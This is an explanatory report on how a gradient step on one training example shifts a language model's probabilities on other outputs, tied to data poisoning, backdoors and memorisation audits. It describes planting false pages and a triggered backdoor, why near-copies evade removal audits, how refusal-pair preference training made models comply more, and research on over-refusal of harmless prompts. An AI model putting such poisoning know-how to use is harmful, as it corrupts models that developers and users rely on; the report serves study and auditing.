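# How training on one example changes a language model's confidence in other outputs, and what this means for data poisoning and memorisation audits

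## What does it mean for one example to change a model's confidence in another output?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make a very large collection of writing more probable. All of the model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so an adjustment for one text also changes the probabilities of other texts, sometimes including ones that a human reader would call unrelated.

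This matters to attackers, who may be able to change how the finished model behaves by placing texts in its training data. It also matters to investigators, who may want to know which training texts led a model to reproduce a private letter or give dangerous advice. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models can reproduce whole passages of their training data word for word, even though one might expect any single text to leave almost no trace, given the size of modern training sets.

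### Tokens, logits and confidence

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, given the first four words of "The bakery opens at seven", a model might assign the highest probability to "eight", a moderate one to "seven" and a small one to "noon". To write text, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation.

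To calculate probabilities, the model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "eight", 1 for "seven" and 0 for "noon". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own, so lowering only the logit of "eight" makes "noon" more likely.

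Most outputs are longer than one token. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "seven" has a probability of 0.245 and "sharp" has a probability of 0.10 after "seven", then "seven sharp" has a probability of 0.0245. These products soon become too small to work with easily, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a probability of one in 32,000, which becomes a log-probability of −10.37. An output that is certain has a log-probability of 0, and less likely outputs have more negative values. The log-probability of "seven sharp" is −1.41 − 2.30 = −3.71.

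In this report, confidence means the probability that a model assigns to a given output after a given prompt, usually expressed as a logarithm. A model can be highly confident in a false output, such as a wrong opening time. Doubling a probability always adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, whether the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8 or from one in a million to two in a million. A sizeable change in log-probability can therefore leave an output about as rare in practice as before.

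### What happens in training

How badly a model predicted a text is usually measured by the loss, the negative log-probability the model gave to the tokens that actually occur. In the example, the loss at "seven" is 1.41, and it would be zero if the model had been certain of the word. During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens rather than from its own guesses, so a single sentence yields a prediction and a loss at every position. Researchers can use the same procedure to measure the log-probability of any output after any prompt, without waiting for the model to write that output itself.

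The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: it gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. A gradient step, or update, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, developers seldom take a step on one text alone. They combine the losses of a group of texts, called a batch, and take one step for the whole batch, so the bakery sentence would share its step with the other texts in its batch.

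Suppose that one step on the bakery sentence raises the logit of "seven" from 1 to 1.2 and lowers that of "eight" from 2 to 1.9. The probability of "seven" rises from 0.245 to 0.302, and its log-probability from −1.41 to −1.20. "Eight" is still the most likely word, at 0.607, so a program that always writes the most likely token would produce the same text as before the step. Someone who reads only the outputs can therefore miss a considerable change in confidence.

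Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous general corpus, often only once. *Large Language Models -- the Future of Fundamental Physics?* (2025) puts the typical size at between a hundred billion and a hundred trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. Basic supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token, but developers often make several passes, called epochs, over the data. Some other forms of fine-tuning also deliberately lower the probability of outputs that people have rejected.

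### Updating and observing examples

The study of how training on one example alters a model's predictions on others goes by the name of learning dynamics, which Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply to language models. The terms for the two roles come from Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis. The updating example is the one on which the model takes the gradient step. The observing example is another prompt and output, whose probability the researcher measures before and after:

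change in confidence = log-probability after the step − log-probability before it

The training step does not use the observing example. This example may share its prompt with the updating example, as when a researcher trains on "The bakery opens at seven" and then measures the model's confidence in "eight" after "The bakery opens at". Or it may keep the output and change the prompt, such as "seven" after "The number of strings on a violin is". Ren and Sutherland are interested in the second case because a model that has learned the answer to one question may start to use phrases from it in answering another. The prompt and output may also both differ from those in the updating example.

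### What "unrelated" can mean

"Unrelated" can mean at least three things when applied to texts. The simplest is that the texts share no words. By this standard, "Fresh loaves go on sale an hour after six" is unrelated to the bakery sentence, although it reports nearly the same fact. "Snow White lived with seven dwarfs" counts as related to the bakery sentence because both contain the word "seven".

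A reader is more likely to take "unrelated" to mean that the truth of one text has no bearing on the truth of the other, as with the bakery's hours and the number of strings on a violin. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) uses the word in roughly this sense when it describes priming, in which a model that has learned a new fact applies it in contexts where it does not belong. If training on the bakery sentence made a model more likely to say that violins have seven strings, that would be priming.

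The remaining idea, gradient similarity, concerns the model rather than the texts. Two examples have high gradient similarity if training on each would move the parameters in much the same direction. For a small enough step, the change in the observing example's log-probability is approximately the learning rate times the inner product of the two examples' log-probability gradients. This inner product is positive when the gradients' directions agree, negative when they conflict, and zero when they are at right angles. Gradient similarity is therefore the only one of these ideas that directly predicts the effect of a single training step.

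The effect of one example on another often matches human judgement of how similar they are, but not always. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, Ren found strong mutual effects between 4 and 9, which look alike, but also between 6 and 7, which do not. Word overlap and gradients can also give different results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a standard search method based on shared words is better than gradient methods at finding the relevant training texts on some benchmarks and worse on others.

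Gradient similarity also changes as the parameters change, so training on one text can have almost no effect on the model's confidence in another early in training and a strong effect later. The effect can also differ between models. When a text described as unrelated changes an output, "unrelated" usually means that the two differ in wording or logic. If their gradients had no similarity at that moment, one small training step on the text could hardly have changed the model's confidence in the output.

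### One step, many exposures, or any exposure at all

"The effect of an example" is just as ambiguous, and its ambiguity does more harm because people readily treat evidence about one effect as evidence about another.

The effect of one gradient step is the before-and-after change already described. It is the change that a particular update makes to the model's confidence in a particular output, given the current parameters. It is easy to measure, since it takes only one update and a confidence reading before and after. But it applies to one point in training and doesn't account for the updates that follow.

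The effect of repeated exposure is the total change in confidence after the model trains on the same text many times, either because the corpus contains copies or because the developers make several passes. Multiplying the effect of the first step by the number of exposures does not give this total. As the model comes to predict "seven" with near certainty, the loss approaches zero and the gradient shrinks with it, so later exposures add less. Training on other texts also changes the same parameters in the meantime. Ren treats accumulated influence separately from the influence of one step, and shows that the balance of influence from different texts can shift enough for an output to gain probability early in training and lose it later.

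The effect of including an example in the training set is the difference in confidence between a model trained with the text and one trained without it, under otherwise equal conditions. This comparison shows whether the finished model would be as confident if it had never seen the text. Suppose that a hundred web pages give the bakery's opening time. A step on any one of them may raise the probability of "seven", but including that page makes almost no difference to the finished model, which would have learned the same fact from the other ninety-nine. Later training can also weaken a step's effect, which is why Lesci and colleagues distinguish the difference just after the model trains on a text from the difference that remains at the end of the run. Even just after the step, comparing models trained with and without the text is not the same as comparing one model before and after the step,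 because the before-and-after change also includes the effect of the other examples in the batch.

Training also involves chance, in the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs on identical data will generally produce somewhat different models, so a careful comparison averages over several runs with the text and several without. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the effect of removing an example the gold standard for measuring its contribution, but says that computing it exactly is infeasible because the model would have to be retrained for each example. Most work on large models therefore relies on estimates that take less compute.

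Some of those estimates are exact values of a different quantity. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about influence, the general term for the change in a model's output caused by adding, removing or reweighting a training example. The paper shows that training examples can rank differently depending on whether influence is measured by a single update on an example, a small increase in its weight, or its removal, even when each quantity is computed without error.

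### The poisoner and the auditor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a rival might publish pages saying that the bakery opens at nine, hoping that a developer will collect them as training data. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, the model might output "nine" when a question about the bakery's opening time includes the phrase "according to the locals", and "seven" otherwise. Ordinary testing would probably miss this backdoor, since questions without the trigger get the right answer.

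In the causal sense that Lesci and colleagues adopt, memorisation is how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict that same text. The updating example and the observing example are then the same, and comparing models trained with and without the text gives the measure called counterfactual memorisation. Training data attribution starts from an output and estimates which training examples caused it and how much each contributed. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states the underlying question as how a prediction would change if someone altered or removed a particular training example.

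A poisoner asks how adding a text to the training data would change a model, and an auditor asks how leaving one out would have changed it. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on selecting training data for robots, defines both effects as changes in the model's performance. For the same text and the same remaining data, the two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign. The poisoner wants to make the change large before training, and the auditor wants to find out afterwards where it was large. Usually neither can observe it, because the poisoner seldom knows what else the developer will train on and the auditor does not have the model that would have existed without the suspect text.

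Near-copies are a particular problem for auditors. If an attacker plants fifty near-copies of a page, removing any one of them may change little, because the other forty-nine would still have almost the same effect, even when the fifty together determine the model's answer.

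## Why does a single gradient step move the probabilities of other outputs?

All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so a gradient step on one example can also change the probabilities of other outputs. Anyone who can compute the model's gradients can estimate these changes before taking the step. Ren and Sutherland break this estimate into three factors. G measures how far the model's prediction on the example being trained on is from the target. K measures how similar that example's gradients are to those of the other example, whose probabilities are being observed. A accounts for the requirement that the other example's probabilities sum to one.

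### Deriving the formula

Ren derives the formula for a classifier, a model that picks one label for each input. The same algebra applies to a language model predicting a single token.

Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. The change in an output's log-probability is therefore roughly its slope with respect to the parameters multiplied by the change in the parameters:

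change in log-probability ≈ (gradient of the log-probability on the observing example) · (change in parameters)

This is a first-order approximation. The gradient step changes the parameters by minus the learning rate, η, times the gradient of the loss on the updating example.

The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule splits each of these two gradients into two parts. For the observing example, the parts are the response of the log-probabilities to the logits, which is A, and the response of the logits to the parameters. For the updating example, they are the response of the logits to the parameters and the response of the loss to the logits, which is G. Multiplying together the two responses of logits to parameters gives K, and the whole formula becomes:

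change in log-probabilities on the observing example = −η × A × K × G + error

With a vocabulary of V tokens, G is a list of V numbers, and A and K are V-by-V tables. The result is a list of V changes, one for each token that could follow the observing prompt. Apart from the error, each change equals the learning rate times the inner product of the two examples' log-probability gradients, so the formula is a more detailed version of the earlier rule for small steps.

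### What the three terms do

For the usual loss, G is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list that has 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. In the bakery example, where "seven" is the correct word, G is 0.665 for "eight", 0.245 − 1 = −0.755 for "seven" and 0.090 for "noon". The formula has a minus sign, so the step raises the logit of "seven" and lowers the other two. It lowers "eight" the most because "eight" had the highest predicted probability.

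K determines how much of this push reaches the observing example, and which tokens receive it. Each entry in K is the inner product of two gradients, one for a token's logit after the observing prompt and one for a token's logit after the updating prompt. K depends on the two prompts and the current parameters, but not on the target. It is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and "empirical" means computed from an actual network.

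A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on the observing example, from each token's own change. If all the logits rose by 0.4, the result would be zero for every token, because softmax would give the same probabilities as before.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after both prompts, and the target is token 3. Then G is (0.6, 0.3, −0.9). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learning rate be 1 and K be 0.5 times the identity matrix. Each entry of G then affects only the same token's logit on the observing prompt, scaled by 0.5.

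| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| G | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Change in logit | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.45 |
| Estimated change in log-probability | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.63 |
| Exact change in log-probability | −0.149 | +0.001 | +0.601 |
| New probability | 0.517 | 0.300 | 0.182 |

The weighted average of the logit changes is 0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.18. Subtracting it from each change gives the estimates in the fourth row. Token 2's logit falls by slightly less than the average, so the token does not lose probability.

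Applying softmax to the new logits gives the exact changes, which show that the estimate is too high by about 0.029 for each token. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, the error would be about 0.00025, because it shrinks roughly with the square of the learning rate. In a real network, the logits also change nonlinearly with the parameters, which adds to the error. In Ren's expression, the error grows with the squares of the learning rate, the size of the updating example's logit gradients and the size of G. The approximation is therefore least reliable for large steps on badly predicted examples. Ren argues that the error from one step is small in normal training, partly because developers often cap the size of gradients, but accepts that the neglected terms can matter over a long training run.

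A gradient step on a surprising target changes probabilities more than a step on an expected one. If the target in the example had been token 1, which already had a probability of 0.6, G would have been (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the estimated rise in the target's log-probability on the observing prompt would have been 0.13 instead of 0.63. If the model had already given the target a probability of 0.99, no entry of G would have been larger than 0.01 in magnitude, and the step would have changed very little on any prompt unless K was very large. A planted page with a false opening time for the bakery would therefore change the model's probabilities more at first than another page with the familiar time, if the two had the same K.

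A real K is rarely a multiple of the identity matrix, and its other entries can redirect the push. Suppose K had the same numbers but swapped tokens 2 and 3, so that a push towards token 3 on the updating prompt became a push towards token 2 on the observing prompt. The estimated changes would be −0.24, +0.51 and −0.09, so the trained token would become less likely. Researchers usually summarise K by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the swap leaves this norm unchanged. Ren acknowledges that most of his analysis uses only the norm and so ignores direction. When the norm is large, one example can strongly affect another, but the norm doesn't determine which outputs become more likely.

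### Handwritten digits

Ren demonstrates the one-step effect by training a classifier for one step on an image of a 4 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The step raises the probability of the label "4" for that image. It also raises the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which makes the model slightly more likely to misread the 9. The predictions for an image of a 0 barely change. Ren used a large learning rate to make the differences visible, so they are larger than usual.

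For these effects to build up over many steps, K has to stay relatively large for the same pairs of examples. Ren tracked K's norm over about 1,000 passes through the data. The first 30 or so passes were messy. After that, the average norm still changed considerably, but the ranking of the digits by how strongly training on a given digit could affect them stayed fairly stable. As training went on, strong pairings such as 4 with 9 became visible in the model's predictions, then faded as the model came close to fitting the data.

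The effects were not quite symmetric. Swapping the updating and observing examples leaves the norm of K the same but changes G and A, because the model's predictions on the two images differ. An auditor who finds that training on one text strongly affects the model's confidence in another cannot assume that the reverse effect is equally strong.

### How stable is gradient similarity?

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) notes that K stays constant throughout training in a randomly initialised network with infinitely wide layers. Real networks have layers of finite width, and their K changes as training updates the parameters. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fixed kernel cannot be the central explanation of deep learning, since it would only pass information from training examples to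 other inputs in ways set at the start of training.

Fine-tuning is closer to the theoretical case than pretraining is. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured K while fine-tuning language models and found that its size changed but its direction barely did. The cosine similarity between the initial and later K could stay above 0.99, where 1 means that one table is an exact positive multiple of the other. The paper concludes that the initial K is good enough to predict which training data will be useful throughout fine-tuning. Ren's analysis needs a weaker condition, that the ranking of effects stays roughly the same. He says the analysis becomes less certain when training substantially changes the model's internal representations, which makes it riskier to apply the results to pretraining.

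*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) tracked the terms of the formula over 500 epochs of preference training of a vision-language model. The log-probabilities changed by a fairly steady amount per step, and the paper attributes the shifting pattern of influence mainly to the model's growing confidence in its predictions. This is weaker evidence about K, because the paper used a proxy for K built from the sizes of the other terms.

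G changes much faster than K. Ren shows the consequences with a small network that learns to sort points into three overlapping clusters. Some points lie near the centre of one cluster but carry the label of another. During training, the model's prediction for such a point first moves towards the cluster where the point lies and then turns towards the wrong label. At first the correctly labelled neighbours have the most influence on the prediction, because there are many of them and the model still predicts them badly. Once the model has learned them, their G is close to zero and they barely affect the prediction. The mislabelled point still has a large G, so the model eventually learns its wrong label.

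This effect comes from repeated exposure and would not appear in a single step. It suggests that an example that contradicts its neighbours may have most of its effect late in training, after the model has learned them.

### From one token to a whole answer

The formula also works for answers of many tokens, because in this kind of training the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, and a causal mask prevents it from using later ones. Each position then behaves like a separate classification problem whose input is the prompt plus the earlier tokens of the answer.

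Every position in the updating answer can affect every position in the observing answer. To find the change at position *m* of the observing answer, Ren adds up the contributions from all positions *l* of the updating answer:

change at position *m* = −η × sum over *l* of (A at *m* × K between *m* and *l* × G at *l*) + error

Adding up the changes for the tokens that actually appear in the observing answer then gives the change in its total log-probability.

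Because the input now includes the answer so far, the formula can also compare two answers to the same prompt. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, K has more than a billion entries for each pair of positions. In their language-model experiments, Ren and Sutherland therefore rely mainly on measured log-probabilities and use the formula to explain which ones rise and which fall.

### Which other answers gain probability?

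Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families. They used two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a less preferred one. From each dataset they took 5,000 examples at random and trained the models on the preferred answers for several epochs. For 500 of the same prompts, they also measured the log-probabilities of many other answers, which included:

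- rewordings of the preferred answer, and answers with the same format but a different meaning;
- the less preferred answer and rewordings of it;
- preferred answers to other questions, some from the training set and some from a separate test set;
- unrelated English sentences, such as one about a purple cat dancing under the stars;
- the words of the preferred answer in random order.

The preferred answer gained log-probability throughout training. Its rewordings also rose at first but then fell, although training did not directly penalise them. The scrambled answers fell steadily. Ren reports similar trends across the models. The curves average over the 500 prompts, so they do not show how much individual prompts varied.

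Ren explains these curves by two opposing effects. Training on the preferred answer pulls up the probabilities of similar answers through K. But probabilities must sum to one, so raising the preferred answer's probability leaves less for all other outputs combined. Early in training, G is large, and the upward pull on rewordings is the stronger effect. As the model becomes confident in the preferred answer, G shrinks, the pull weakens, and the rewordings' probabilities begin to fall. Scrambled text is too different from the preferred answer to be pulled up much at any stage. The next section covers the different effects of training a model to make an answer less likely.

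One of Ren's comparisons tests this explanation more closely. Preferred answers from the test set resemble the trained answer more than the unrelated sentences do, because they are also helpful replies. If the explanation is right, the preferred answers' early gains should last longer. Ren compared when the two kinds of text began their lasting decline, and the unrelated sentences tended to do so earlier.

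These curves all cover several epochs of training on thousands of examples, so they are evidence about repeated exposure, not a single step. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, argues that analyses of individual updates miss the model's cumulative evolution. Ren and Sutherland's curves capture that evolution, but they cannot show how much of it came from any one example. The one-step formula offers an explanation for the shape of the curves, and the experiments support that explanation, but they did not measure K for each pair of answers.

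### Answering one question with the answer to another

The most surprising result was that the log-probability of preferred answers to *other* questions in the training set kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than that of the correct answer. These answers make no sense after the prompt on which the researchers measured them. Preferred answers from the test set fit the prompt just as poorly, but their log-probability rose and then fell.

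The important difference is that the model had trained on the first group of answers, each after its own prompt. According to Ren, the probability of such an answer therefore rises both because it resembles the correct answer and because the model trained on the answer itself. He argues that the second effect should be stronger when the two questions are similar.

Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for some hallucinations, in which a model states something false or invented as though it were true. Ren uses an example from Ravichander and colleagues, in which a user requests Python code to calculate an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, with the library scikit-learn. The model's code imports a function called "fscore", which does not exist in that library. The model may have learned the name from forum posts that discussed the score informally, then used it where real code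 was needed.

Ren and Sutherland call their explanation hypothetical, and the evidence justifies that caution. The test-set answers are a useful control because they rule out the possibility that the model was simply becoming more confident in anything written in the dataset's style. But a rising log-probability doesn't mean that the model will ever write the misplaced answer. Ren also notes that a change in confidence is not the same as a change in what a model can do. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to show that fine-tuned models produce these borrowed answers, and do so more often when K between the two questions is large. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* studies a related effect, priming, more directly.

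### Adam and batches

The formula assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, but it needs little change for batches. To first order, the effects of the examples in a batch add up, so each contributes its own K × G, divided by the batch size if the developers average the losses.

The formula is harder to apply to Adam, the optimiser that most developers of language models use in some form. Adam carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, which is called momentum, so the update on one text also depends on the texts before it. It also divides the step for each parameter by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. If Adam takes short steps along the parameters that two examples share, the examples can affect each other less than the formula predicts, even if they seem similar under K. A more accurate version of K would weight each parameter by how much Adam scales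 its step. Ren mentions momentum as a possible addition in future work.

The choice of optimiser can greatly affect how quickly parts of the loss fall. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (September 2026) compares the same toy model trained with stochastic gradient descent, the plain method that Ren assumes, and with Adam. One component of the loss fell in proportion to training time raised to the power −0.33 with stochastic gradient descent, but only −0.08 with Adam. At these rates, ten times as much training would reduce that component by about 53 per cent with stochastic gradient descent and about 17 per cent with Adam. The paper did not measure effects between pairs of examples, but its results suggest that a formula based on plain gradient descent may be a poor guide to the size of those effects under Adam, even where it correctly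 predicts which examples affect each other.

### A test on larger models

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the decomposition to models with up to eight billion parameters. It studied over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, and the smallest more than 75 per cent, but the models also refused over 20 per cent of the harmless look-alikes.

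The refusals also began to spread to ordinary requests, although the training data taught the model to refuse only harmful prompts. After a prompt asking what happens when a hurricane forms, the smallest model's total probability for a set of refusals reached about 10 per cent in the early and middle parts of training.

To find out why, Lu and colleagues estimated the norm of K between groups of 25 prompts. It was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and stayed fairly steady throughout fine-tuning. We would expect this from the decomposition if training on refusals for one group raises them for the other. However, the researchers simplified the measurement by considering only the first token of each response, reasoning that it largely determines whether the model refuses. They also approximated K, because computing it in full was infeasible at this size, and like Ren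 they relied on its norm, which does not show which tokens gain probability.

Lu and colleagues also tried to change K. Before the refusal training, they added a stage that taught the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently, which by their analysis should lower K between the two groups. These models refused fewer harmless prompts and kept most of the safety benefit. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause and over-refusal fell. It is not conclusive, because the extra stage could have helped the models tell the prompts apart in ways that the norm of K doesn't measure. The stage also used 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest, a set of test prompts that was one of the study's five over-refusal benchmarks, so the results on the other four are more informative.

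## When does an update lower other probabilities, and where does the probability go?

Since probabilities sum to one, raising one output's probability lowers the combined probability of all other outputs after the same prompt, but it need not lower each of them. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and one gradient step, applied directly to the logits with a learning rate of 1, raises the fourth. The new probabilities are about 0.498, 0.336, 0.124 and 0.041. Only the most likely token loses probability, and the other three gain.

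Some training methods deliberately lower the probability of certain outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer relative to a frozen copy of the model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Unlearning by gradient ascent is meant to remove a text from a model by reversing the usual training step on it.

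### The squeezing effect

An ordinary step subtracts the prediction error, G in the earlier decomposition, from the logits. A penalty adds it instead. With a learning rate of η, this gives:

change in the penalised token's logit = −η × (1 − its probability)

change in any other token's logit = +η × that token's own probability

All the other logits rise, but the most likely token's logit rises most. A token still loses probability if its logit rises too little compared with the others. The table shows the four tokens after a penalty on the least likely one and, from the same starting point, after the same penalty on the most likely one.

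| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Change in logit, penalising token 4 | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| New probability | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Change in logit, penalising token 1 | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| New probability | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

Penalising token 4 raises only token 1's probability, by 0.083. Token 4's probability was only 0.010 before the update, so nearly all of the gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the update did not target. Penalising token 1 raises the probabilities of all three other tokens.

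When a small step penalises one token, another token gains probability only if its own probability is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the penalised token's probability. This threshold is 0.448 when token 4 is penalised, and only token 1 exceeds it. When token 1 is penalised, the threshold is −0.142, so every other token exceeds it.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. For a classifier in which only the last layer learns, they proved that the penalised label always loses probability and that the most likely of the other labels always gains it. They also described two trends, which they did not prove: the effect is stronger when predictions are concentrated on a few labels and when the penalised label is already unlikely. In a simulation with 50 labels, they penalised a label whose probability was about one in 100,000. The most likely label gained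 probability and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely. Language models are prone to this effect because they have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and usually concentrate their predictions on a few.

Penalties also lack a natural stopping point. An ordinary step shrinks as the model learns its target, but the push on a penalised token's logit grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.40 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. Penalising token 1 three times leaves the four tokens with probabilities of about 0.074, 0.833, 0.085 and 0.007. The first step spread probability across the other tokens, but by the third, tokens 3 and 4 have less than they started with. One update that looks harmless is therefore poor evidence of what many such updates will do.

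### Preferred answers that become less likely

DPO rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Ren and Sutherland saw this when they ran DPO on the models and datasets from their supervised experiments. Their training was off-policy, meaning that people or other models had written the answers in advance, so both could be unlikely under the model being trained. The preferred answer typically gained log-probability at first and then lost it. The rejected answer fell faster, and the other answers they tracked also fell.

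To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's current most likely token at every position in each preferred answer. The average total per answer rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer itself by less, from −130 to −90. The model was putting more probability on its top-ranked tokens, which need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training. The decline was also faster when the model had been fine-tuned for longer before DPO. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, because longer fine-tuning makes predictions more concentrated.

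The logit calculation omits a cancellation that occurs in DPO while the two answers share every preceding token. The upward and downward pushes then act on the same set of probabilities, and the terms that cause squeezing cancel. Squeezing can appear only after the answers diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer penalise outputs to which the model already gave low probability. They tested it on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 1,000 test questions and two other language models as judges. Before DPO, the judges slightly favoured the standard model, as expected. After four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the remedied model in 69 per cent of comparisons and Claude 3 Haiku in 60 per cent.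 The other answers also lost probability more slowly, which supports the explanation, although the win rates come from one small model and exclude answers that had degenerated into repetition.

### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. Some cases were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

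With one-token answers, DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down in the same context, so squeezing on the logits cannot be the cause. Razin and colleagues trace the displacement to the model's internal representations. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding, a vector representing the text so far, and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

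The researchers then tried to make two moderately safe chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was penalising one refusal in favour of another. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The drops on unseen prompts were similar.

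To predict which examples cause the damage, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let P be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred answer, and R the same sum for the rejected answer. Then:

CHES = P · R − P · P

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The score is closely related to gradient similarity, because the kernel K for a model's final layer reduces to inner products between hidden embeddings.

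The researchers sorted a preference dataset by CHES score, took groups of 512 examples from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. Preferred answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups, without exception, and gained probability in low-scoring ones. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor a simpler comparison of the final hidden embeddings predicted the effect.

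Filtering by a length-adjusted version of the score also stopped the fall in refusals when the researchers kept only the 5 to roughly 15 per cent of examples with the lowest scores. When they kept more, the refusal rate fell again, so this method requires discarding about 85 per cent of the data or more. An extra supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Someone who inspects training data by reading it could miss the problem, because a pair in which both answers refuse looks like safety training, yet training on such pairs alone made the models comply more often.

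### Penalising wrong answers that are partly right

GRPO penalises answers that the model has just written, so they are less likely to be improbable. This should weaken the squeezing effect, but other side effects remain. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects for a single update. They had models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters write eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. They then took one GRPO step per question, resetting the model each time. Many correct answers barely gained log-probability, and some lost it. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times larger.

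The worst-affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set, so it answered eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised every token of that answer, including the correct steps it shared with the right answers. Deng and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the tokens whose hidden embeddings most resembled those in correct answers, and the correct answers gained more probability.

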